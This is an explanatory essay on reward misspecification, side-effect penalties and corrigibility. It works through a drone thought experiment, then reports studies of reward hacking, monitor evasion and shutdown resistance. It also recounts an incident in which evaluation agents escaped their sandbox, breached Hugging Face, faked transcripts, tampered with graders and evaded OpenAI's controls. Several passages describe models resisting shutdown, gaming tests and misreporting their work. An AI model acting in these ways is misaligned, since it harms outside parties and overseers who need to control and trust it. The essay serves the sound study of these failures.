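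A very large penalty can ground the drone even if accidents are rare. Suppose the deployer sets the penalty for the operator's death at a million points, and each mission carries a one-in-10,000 chance that the drone kills its operator by accident. The expected penalty is 100 points per mission, which is more than the 70 a compliant mission earns, so the drone scores highest by never taking off.

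### Constraints

Engineers often write safety requirements as constraints instead of penalties. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises one expected total while keeping others within limits:

maximise E[score] subject to E[cost] ≤ limit

Suppose the cost is 1 if the drone kills its operator and 0 otherwise, and the limit is zero. The drone then has to reject any plan with a chance of killing the operator, whether the mission has 10 targets or 2,000. Unreliable detection also matters less, because a 50% chance of a recorded death is still above zero. But the constraint doesn't cover the tower, so destroying it still earns 100 points.

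A limit of exactly zero also forbids every mission with a one-in-10,000 risk of an accident, so in practice the deployer has to allow some risk. Suppose the deployer sets the limit at 1% to leave a margin for error. Ignoring accidents, if the drone may choose its actions at random, its best plan is to use the whole margin by deliberately attacking on 1% of missions, which earns 0.99 × 70 + 0.01 × 100 = 70.3 points on average.

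Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a penalty's weight can represent an implied constraint, because at the right weight the penalized and constrained problems have the same solution. For the drone, that weight is 30 points with ten targets and 60 with twenty. A constraint therefore works much like a penalty that adjusts to how much the drone would gain by violating it. This fixes the 20-target problem, but someone still has to specify the tower in the constraint.

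A broad constraint, such as a ban on irreversible changes, would protect the tower without naming it, but many useful tasks require irreversible changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent whose task is to make an omelette. Such a ban would forbid the agent to break the eggs, however high the reward. It would also forbid the drone to destroy a missile site, since the drone can't rebuild one.

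### Safety before score

Under a strict priority, the drone compares plans on safety first and uses the score only to break ties. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because words in a dictionary are sorted the same way, with the second letter mattering only when the first letters match. If each plan is written as a pair, with the operator's chance of survival first and the expected score second, complying is (1, 70) and killing the operator is (0, 100). The drone complies because 1 is greater than 0, and it would still comply if killing the operator scored a million points.

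Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state this kind of preference as an axiom, which they call Safety First. Let *o*† be the unsafe outcome, and let *p* and *q* be any two prospects that are completely safe. Then for every ε above zero,

ε*o*† + (1 − ε)*p* ≺ *q*

Under Safety First, a prospect with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe prospect, however good the risky one would otherwise be and however dull the safe one. No single reward number can represent such preferences, because they violate the usual assumption in rational choice theory that a small enough risk of the worst outcome is worth taking for some improvement. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough if there is one unsafe outcome and preferences among the safe ones are standard.

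An example of the rule is an agent that plans four steps ahead and can make some moves that carry a 10% chance of disaster. From one starting point, the agent gives up high rewards on its right because the left is safer. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right and collects more reward.

Exact ties like that are rare outside toy examples. A mission with a one-in-10,000 risk of an accident scores (0.9999, 70), and staying in the hangar scores (1, 0), so the drone stays in the hangar. People don't usually rank things this way. Someone who drives across town for a better dinner accepts a tiny risk of a fatal crash. Some algorithms allow some slack on the first priority, but the drone could then use up the slack as it used up the 1% limit.

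Training a system to follow a strict priority is also an active research problem. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents learning algorithms that provably converge to the right policy, and uses them to impose safety constraints. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes earlier methods as heuristics with practical problems, such as failing to reach the goal at all.

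Choosing what to rank first is a more basic question. If safety means only that the operator survives, destroying the tower scores (1, 100) and ranks above complying.

### Putting the off switch first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks deference to the human first, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little irreversible impact, and finally doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum:

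*U* = α₁(deference) + α₂(switch access) + α₃(truthfulness) + α₄(low impact) + α₅(task)

The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅, with gaps wide enough that the task can never outweigh the parts above it. This requires an upper limit on how much the task can be worth.

Nayebi's main proof is about a one-round game in which the agent can wait for a human decision, disable the off switch and act, or shut itself down. Waiting scores +1 for deference and the other two moves score −1. For a drone mission worth at most 100 points, weights of 4,000, 3,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 1 satisfy the theorem's conditions if one constant in those conditions has its most favourable value. Disabling the switch then scores 8,000 points less than waiting on deference alone, far more than the drone could gain by hitting more targets.

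These weights also protect the tower. The switch-access part measures how much an action changes the chance that a human's "off" command would work. It improves on a list of forbidden attacks because the drone loses points for cutting the link by any method, including ones that nobody thought of.

However, with the weights above, the guarantee's conditions no longer hold if a mission is worth more than 500 points, so a deployer who adds targets has to recheck the conditions. The drone also has to learn each part accurately. Nayebi proves that the chance of failure is at most a constant times the error in the learned scores and the planning. If the drone plans perfectly but its learned measure of deference is wrong by 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, the bound with these weights is about 31%. The true chance may be much lower, but the proof no longer rules out frequent failures. Nayebi accepts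 that what remains is the ordinary machine learning problem of collecting data that covers enough situations and generalising well from it.

The definitions also leave some room for a drone to pressure its operator. If it frightened the operator into approving every strike, without lying or tampering with the link, the parts covering deference, switch access and truthfulness would not penalize it. The low-impact part might, depending on what the designers chose to measure.

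Nayebi also reports two negative results. The first concerns worlds where an agent can shut itself down, overwrite its own reward, and reach catastrophes for which it is rewarded. No single reward summed over time meets all the usual criteria for corrigibility in every such world. The second is that if an attacker can modify the agent arbitrarily, no general procedure can decide whether the modified agent will ever break the rules, although its behaviour can be checked over a limited number of steps.

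### Penalising side effects

A side-effect penalty needs no list because it penalizes the agent for changing the world in general. Krakovna and colleagues' version, relative reachability, starts from a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. It then measures how much harder each possible state is to reach from the current state than from the baseline, and averages the results. Breaking a vase incurs a large penalty because every state with an intact vase is now out of reach.

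Turner and colleagues replaced the possible states with a set of extra goals and called the result attainable utility preservation. The agent's reward becomes

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × [Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)]

Here R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at extra goal i after taking action a. The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve the extra goals, the denominator puts this on a common scale, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If doing nothing would leave the agent with a total ability of 100, and an action raises its ability at one goal by 10 and lowers it at another by 10, the penalty is 0.2λ.

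The extra goals don't have to resemble what the designers want. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, reasoning that an agent that stays able to do many things will usually stay able to do the right one. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour, such as not pushing a crate into a corner where the agent couldn't get it out.

One of their tests resembles the drone's situation. The agent had to reach a goal square, but would be shut down within two steps unless it disabled an off switch. The best outcome was to leave the switch alone and not reach the goal. Agents that used attainable utility preservation and could predict the effects of their actions did this. An agent that used relative reachability disabled the switch, and so did an agent that was penalized only for losing abilities, because staying on doesn't make anything harder to achieve.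 The successful version also penalized the agent for gaining abilities.

The drone gains abilities by removing its operator, so its penalty would also have to count gains in ability. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern in some of their own tests of an off switch. They also point out that penalizing an agent for every new ability makes it harder for the agent to make changes that people want.

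A simpler version of attainable utility preservation, which learned by trial and error and compared outcomes only one step ahead, failed the off-switch test. It left the switch alone only when the penalty weight λ was above 1. At those weights, the net reward for reaching the goal, 1 − λ, was negative, so it never completed the ordinary tasks that ended at a goal square.

Lindner and colleagues treat the choice of this weight as one of the main unsolved problems, and cite earlier work finding that the useful range can be very small. The drone example shows how this can happen. Suppose each strike changes the drone's total ability by 20%, since destroying a missile site is a big change, and cutting the link changes it by 5%, however the drone does it. At λ = 40, the penalty is 8 points for each strike and 2 for cutting the link. The drone gets 70 − 56 = 14 points if it complies and 100 − 80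 − 2 = 18 if it attacks, so it attacks. At λ = 60, the penalty for each strike is 12 points, more than the 10 it earns, so the drone stays in its hangar. It flies and obeys only if λ is between about 46 and 50.

A cautious engineer might start with λ at 100 and lower it 20 points at a time until the drone does something useful. The drone would do nothing at 60 and attack at 40. Lindner and colleagues warn about this procedure because fixed steps can jump straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. The range between the two would be wider if cutting the link changed the drone's abilities more, so its width depends a lot on whether the extra goals relate to the operator.

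### Compared with what?

Using the starting state as the baseline causes another problem. The agent is penalized for any difference from that state, including changes other people make, so it has a reason to prevent those changes. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Some agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt so that the customer couldn't eat it.

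Comparing the world with how it would look if the agent had never acted avoids this problem but creates another. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a conveyor belt. Some agents took the vase off, collected the reward, and then put it back so that it broke, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. The researchers call this offsetting.

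One proposed fix keeps rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, so that it has no reason to undo its work. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a new reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it goes on earning rewards after the task is done. A fix meant to stop the agent from breaking vases could therefore bring back its conflict with the overseer.

Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. instead recommend comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. This removes the reason for offsetting, but it assumes that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna et al. point out that if a car would crash when the agent driving it did nothing, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee inside, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A drone in flight has the same problem unless "doing nothing" is defined as something like circling at a safe height, and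 someone has to design that fallback for each kind of system.

Whether the penalty works also depends on how it measures damage. A simple version applies the maximum penalty as soon as the agent can't get back to the baseline, so breaking one vase is penalized as much as breaking a hundred. Under this version, a drone would receive the full penalty for destroying its first missile site and could then kill the operator without any further penalty. Relative reachability was designed to fix this by increasing the penalty as damage puts more states out of reach.

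Even a measure that tracks the amount of damage may not track whether the damage is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a reaction that makes a small amount of toxic waste over one that makes a lot of oxygen. Changing λ doesn't help, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low one risks releasing toxic waste. Designers can add goals that reflect which changes matter, but those goals can also be misspecified.

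Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds. Turner (2022) reports in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that attainable utility preservation also worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to simple rules. But he states that he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

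### Correcting language models

Developers of language models usually correct bad behaviour by training the model on examples of good behaviour, or by having a judge (often another model) score its answers. They rarely set explicit point penalties for harming overseers, but their methods can fail in similar ways to the drone's penalty.

The drone could escape a penalty by making its attack harder to detect, and a language model can learn something similar. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, report that Baker and colleagues (2025) caught far more cheating by reading models' written reasoning than by watching their actions alone, but that training against this monitor taught models to hide their intent.

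Training against a known failure can also reduce that failure and little else. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The company first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the answers also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data.

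Despite this apparent success, the training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this result risky because developers lose a useful warning sign while the underlying problem remains. A deployer who protects only the operator is in a similar position, because the drone will pass a test of whether it kills its operator but could still attack the tower.

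Training the model on conversations in which the assistant carefully advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, rather than facing one itself, worked better. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice matched the result of 85 million tokens of examples built to resemble the test, and the model also did better on the separate audits. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped having Claude rewrite its advice to follow Anthropic's written principles more closely, misbehaviour on the test was 19%.

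These results give some reason to think that a model can learn why an action is wrong and apply that understanding to situations nobody listed. However, they come from one company's models, and the dilemmas were artificial. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking if training rewards it.

Khursheed and colleagues tested that case. They trained some copies of gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, to follow a written set of rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They then trained the original model and the rule-trained copies on coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating. They measured the effect on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. In the prompt, they told the model to stop and report the contradiction.

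In one set of programming problems, the original model cheated on 3% of these tasks before the coding training and 38% afterwards. The two rule-trained versions also learned to cheat, reaching 52% and 13%. The gap between those two figures is only weak evidence of which rules work better, because repeated runs of the same training also varied a lot.

Rewarding the models for following the rules during the coding training didn't reduce cheating on the coding tasks either. The researchers mixed in conversations about the rules, including questions about not gaming a metric, which made up about a quarter of the text the models produced in training. But on short written tasks, which were quite unlike the coding ones, the models that had earlier been trained on the rules still cheated about half as often as the original.

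Khursheed and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single, fairly small model and that it could cheat in every coding environment, which makes this a harsher test than ordinary training. For comparison, they had the rule-trained models practise fixing software bugs, with graders that restored the original tests before marking, so editing the tests earned nothing. After that training, one version cheated on 0.5% of the same impossible problems and the other on 6.4%, compared with 52% and 13% when training had rewarded cheating.

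## Have AI systems done harm in pursuit of a score?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to, and most were looking for clues about how their work would be scored.

The two main accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation, which a longer technical report details. OpenAI also gave access to three outside researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

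### From a note to a break-in

The evaluation, called ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. It ran them without some of the safeguards that its public products have, to see the full extent of the models' abilities.

The trouble had started two months earlier, in training. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent working on a spreadsheet task on 8 May couldn't open the online files it needed. It tried and failed to reach the internet through a shared service that supplied software packages. On 12 May an agent with a similar problem left a note on that service asking whether any other agent had a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May agents were getting onto the internet. An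 OpenAI team saw some of this at the time. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to the agents' activity but advised that the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the traffic knocked out the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the evaluations on 7 July.

Agents had a new message board running the next day. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and by 13 July roughly 1,200 of them had used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Nearly all of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

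On 10 July an agent found valid, publicly available Hugging Face credentials online and shared them with the others. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to extract private data from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attackers ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production data servers, downloaded four private code repositories and saw a limited amount of internal data.

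The attack faded partly by accident, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment at around 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process killed the agents. Hugging Face locked out the remaining ones on 13 July.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Some ExploitGym tasks may have no solution. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

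Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting anything. They could have submitted these flags for full marks. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they wrote in their reasoning that they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail them if they hadn't used the intended weakness. That reasoning may leave out part of what drove them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents spent days trying to defeat one. OpenAI acknowledges that this did not improve their scores.

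The agents worked on replacing the test programs with easier ones, altering the records of what they had done, and tampering with the grading. They were interested in Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other runs there that would reveal how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several reasons.

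| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents were mainly after the scorer in around 60% of cases, and after solutions or other agents' records in around 30%. OpenAI gives a slightly different main motive, which is that the agents were trying to look up solutions online. The investigators had no time to check the classifications closely, so the exact split is uncertain, but both accounts agree that the agents were trying to pass the test.

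The agents were in much the same position as the drone that is penalized only when somebody catches it. They expected to lose everything if the scorer detected how they had got the flag, so hiding the evidence looked as valuable as solving the task. Agents successfully faked entries in at least 96 transcripts. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests, and in the cases they saw, the agents wrote about fooling the automated scorer, not people.

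An agent's own score doesn't explain all of this conduct. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to wreck their own run, so that the others could learn about the scorer. Many had little to lose, since they thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag. But one agent still had a very large budget and hesitated to lose it, then gave in after other agents urged it to sacrifice itself. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training in which agents worked together through an official tool. If so, it looks more like goal misgeneralisation than a misspecified reward, because the agents were right to help each other in those training tasks but not here.

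### Objections, but no report to a human

Many agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. Others were inconsistent about what they objected to. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the email as social engineering. An agent that carried on gave a typical reason: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

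Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, or that there was no user to tell, though they didn't look for a way to reach one. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

An ordinary agent would probably speak up more often than these numbers indicate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. The 1,200 were therefore a poor sample of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

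The investigation was also limited because the researchers had six days on site, could not query the main model, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. This tendency would most affect the finding that agents seldom tried to deceive people, and Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out stronger examples of deception.

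### Inside OpenAI's own systems

From 13 July, as the attack on Hugging Face wound down, agents turned back to OpenAI's research computers. One planted an altered test program where the evaluation might load it. Loading it would have let the agent complete its task, but OpenAI found no sign that this happened.

On 19 July agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster that ran virtual machines, and reached credentials for other internal services. The same day, agents running on a different internal model, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, came across keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the package service.

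An alert that day led OpenAI's staff to the activity. On 20 July they connected it to the break-in, which Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier. By then agents had been using OpenAI's systems to pass messages for about ten weeks. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The outside researchers could not examine this last week, so the public has only the company's account of it.

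### One cheat leads to another

We can't tell from the July transcripts how much the agents led each other to cheat, because the agents on the board were probably already inclined to do so. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this directly in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with the design and analysis of each experiment fixed in advance.

Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to get round the tests, and to write ABORT and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for instance with code that recognised the test's input and returned the wrong answer.

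Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of what each member had submitted in the previous round. In that record, an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents after Vaid removed it from their instructions. The original instructions had banned the cheat while describing a score that rewarded it, and many agents pursued the score despite the ban. The deployer's mixed messages partly explain this, but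 the ban was explicit and the agents had an approved way to stop.

Rejecting cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. These labels may have a limited effect because a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test.

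To test how far one agent's cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Each network had one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code, and submissions were unlabelled. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating was 12% after three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

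That last comparison is weaker evidence of causation than the experiments in which Vaid changed one line of the record, because agents weren't randomly assigned a cheating neighbour. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but results varied widely between models. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking may depend on the setting, because another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

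### How many successes are cheats?

Vaid chose problems that nobody could pass honestly, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 covers long, difficult tasks on which many agents succeeded without cheating. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary on the report's findings, 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating.

METR (2026) also documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their task, deceived their operators, or both. One agent made a fake screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that the work was done. Another accidentally saw the right answer, then widened its stated margin of error so that its result wouldn't look too good. METR drew the incidents from published reports, private reports by companies and its own tests, so the total doesn't show how common such conduct is.

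Cheating can also leave an evaluator without a usable result. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often that METR couldn't confidently measure its abilities. This itself harms oversight because developers use such measurements to decide which safeguards a model needs.

### Who was harmed

Hugging Face suffered the clearest harm. Agents also took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it to launch the attack. OpenAI lost control of part of its research systems, and its evaluation no longer measured what it was meant to.

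There appears to be no documented case of a deployed AI system physically injuring its overseer to raise its score. The scenario in which a drone kills its operator remains a thought experiment.

The July agents targeted an automated scorer that they thought stood between them and a pass. Amodei and colleagues had warned of this kind of tampering in 2016. No operator was vetoing the agents' actions, so attacking a person would have gained them nothing.

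The incident weakens one objection to the drone story, that a system learning by trial and error would almost never stumble on an attack with many steps. These agents could plan, and they combined dozens of steps over several days to get around an obstacle they had only read about. It is unknown whether they would have treated a human obstacle the same way, and OpenAI's agreement with the outside researchers did not cover whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

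### A lesson from training or a fault to repair?

When OpenAI reviewed its training runs, it found that models had received rewards for similar conduct. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular timestamp on a site with no control for setting one. It gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and also received a reward. This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

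Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned that training can reward models for high scores rather than for helping people, that models may learn to game the grading, and that this could end with AI systems taking power. The podcast host Robert Wiblin similarly argues that developers reward a model for convincing them that it has solved a problem, when they think they are rewarding it for solving the problem. If the model can't do a task, cheating may be the only way to convince them.

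In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, and it now rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym by more than 99%. Other evidence also suggests that the fault can be repaired. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't cheat in Vaid's experiments despite having every opportunity, and the models that Khursheed and colleagues trained on bug fixes seldom cheated if cheating had earned nothing during training.

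A hundredfold reduction is a big improvement, but it would be less reassuring in a group of agents that copy one another. It would cut 700 attackers to seven, and in July it took only one agent to start the main board and one to find the credentials. Broken tasks are also not that rare. OpenAI concedes that, at the scale of its training, it is difficult to ensure every problem has a legitimate solution, and that cheating can be hard to tell from a clever shortcut. NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Kai Chen, who runs the company's alignment research team, as calling the problem "not something you can solve overnight".

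There is strong evidence that models game graders, but the July transcripts offer little support for the further step that Christiano's warning requires, from gaming a grader to taking power from people. Whether repairs will be enough depends on whether developers can correct their rewards faster than models find new ways around them. In this case OpenAI was slow. Cheating had been rising during training, but the company identified the trend only when it looked back after the break-in.

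## Do current AI systems resist being stopped?

Some current AI systems resist being stopped in some tests, and how often they resist depends heavily on how people word their instructions. The July attack offers little evidence of such resistance, because no overseer was blocking the agents. Experiments in which researchers interrupt a model mid-task provide better evidence.

### A shutdown partway through a maths task

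The largest of these experiments comes from Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 language models. Each model had to solve a list of maths problems and run a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the model received a warning that its next use of the command would trigger a script to shut it down. It could accept this and leave the list unfinished, or interfere with the script and carry on. A trial counted as resistance if the model answered later problems.

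Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to allow it. He doesn't find this surprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption.

More worryingly, some resistance persisted after researchers added a line to the user's message telling the model to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the message said that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

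Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. This is awkward for deployers, who normally put their rules there. Across all the variations, some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

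Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* tests the same idea on a physical robot. A language model controlled a robot dog that had to patrol a room containing a button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", which would turn the dog off at its next action. After seeing a person press the button through the dog's camera, the model tried to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, for example by editing the code that carried it out. An instruction to allow shutdown made this less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

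Ten trials are too few to tell whether the real robot dog behaved differently from the simulated one, since a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% would fit the result. The dog could resist only because the people who built the system chose to let the model controlling it change the shutdown code.

### Were the instructions unclear?

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a paper from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, offers a simpler explanation than a wish to survive. It argues that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and couldn't tell which took priority.

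The team built its own version of the maths task and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 trials for each set of instructions. Its measure of compliance was stricter than Palisade's because the model had to run the shutdown command immediately, and even looking around the file system first counted as a failure.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
| --- | --- |
| Finish the problems, with no advance word about shutdown | 7% |
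| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction, and the model should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Finish the problems, with the shutdown arriving only after the answers are in | 100% |

The last two rows suggest that the model had no strong drive to survive. If it had one, the threat of deletion should have brought some resistance back, and finishing the maths should not have made it willing to shut down. The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and the smaller o4-mini, which never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 trials.

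Gemini's written reasoning fits this explanation. When it had advance notice of the shutdown and still failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to complete its task, or at least save its progress. In 89% of those failures, its reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A member of the team compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might reasonably conclude that the puzzle is to get the key anyway.

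One critic in the discussion below the report did not think the original warning was very ambiguous, because a person who is given a maths quiz and told to let a visitor take their pen would not hide the pen.

A small replication supports the team's result. In a one-week project that BlueDot published, a participant ran Palisade's code on o4-mini, 100 times for each set of instructions. The model resisted 15% of the time with Palisade's wording and never with wording modelled on Google DeepMind's.

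A model that shows no failures in 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, or up to about 0.3% if it shows none in 1,000. Google DeepMind accepts that more trials might reveal a few failures, and that resistance could return in a modified version of the test.

The 97% figure and the 100% compliance are compatible because an explicit instruction can still leave the priorities unclear. Grok 4's resistance nearly disappeared once the wording clarified them. Google DeepMind also tested Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than the prompt it had written. One difference is that Google DeepMind's prompt explained how to comply. The team had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently because it treated inaction as the way to accept a shutdown, and this counted as a failure under the strict measure.

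Ambiguity doesn't explain everything, though. There is no obvious reason it would make an instruction work less well in the system prompt than in the user's message. In some other runs of the maths task, warning the models that they would never run again substantially raised resistance. This is what we would expect if the models had a survival drive, but the warning also made the situation less believable.

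Critics mainly dispute what the clear wording proves. One argued that the models may well have inferred that avoiding shutdown would help with the task, but gave priority to an explicit order. On this view, the wording blocks one undesirable strategy without changing the reasoning that leads to it, so a deployer would have to foresee and forbid each new strategy. A defender replied that a model that resists because of the task in its prompt is importantly different from one that seeks to survive whatever its task. The first kind is fairly easy to control if people can state a general priority in plain language and the model follows it.

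The experiments can't settle that disagreement because they test only one strategy. They give good evidence that these models had no drive to survive strong enough to override a clear instruction. But clear instructions help only if the deployer knows in advance which conflicts they need to resolve. Google DeepMind makes a similar point, and treats the maths result more as a sign of possible accidents than as a sign of a model pursuing its own agenda.

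### Does the model expect a grade?

Another explanation is that the resistance comes from training. Reasoning models practise on many tasks that a program marks automatically. A model trained this way may go on acting as if a hidden grader marked every task, and so put finishing the maths problems ahead of an instruction to allow shutdown. Consistent with this, three OpenAI models avoided shutdown in at most 1 of 100 runs when the prompt described a marking scheme that gave points for shutting down once the warning arrived.

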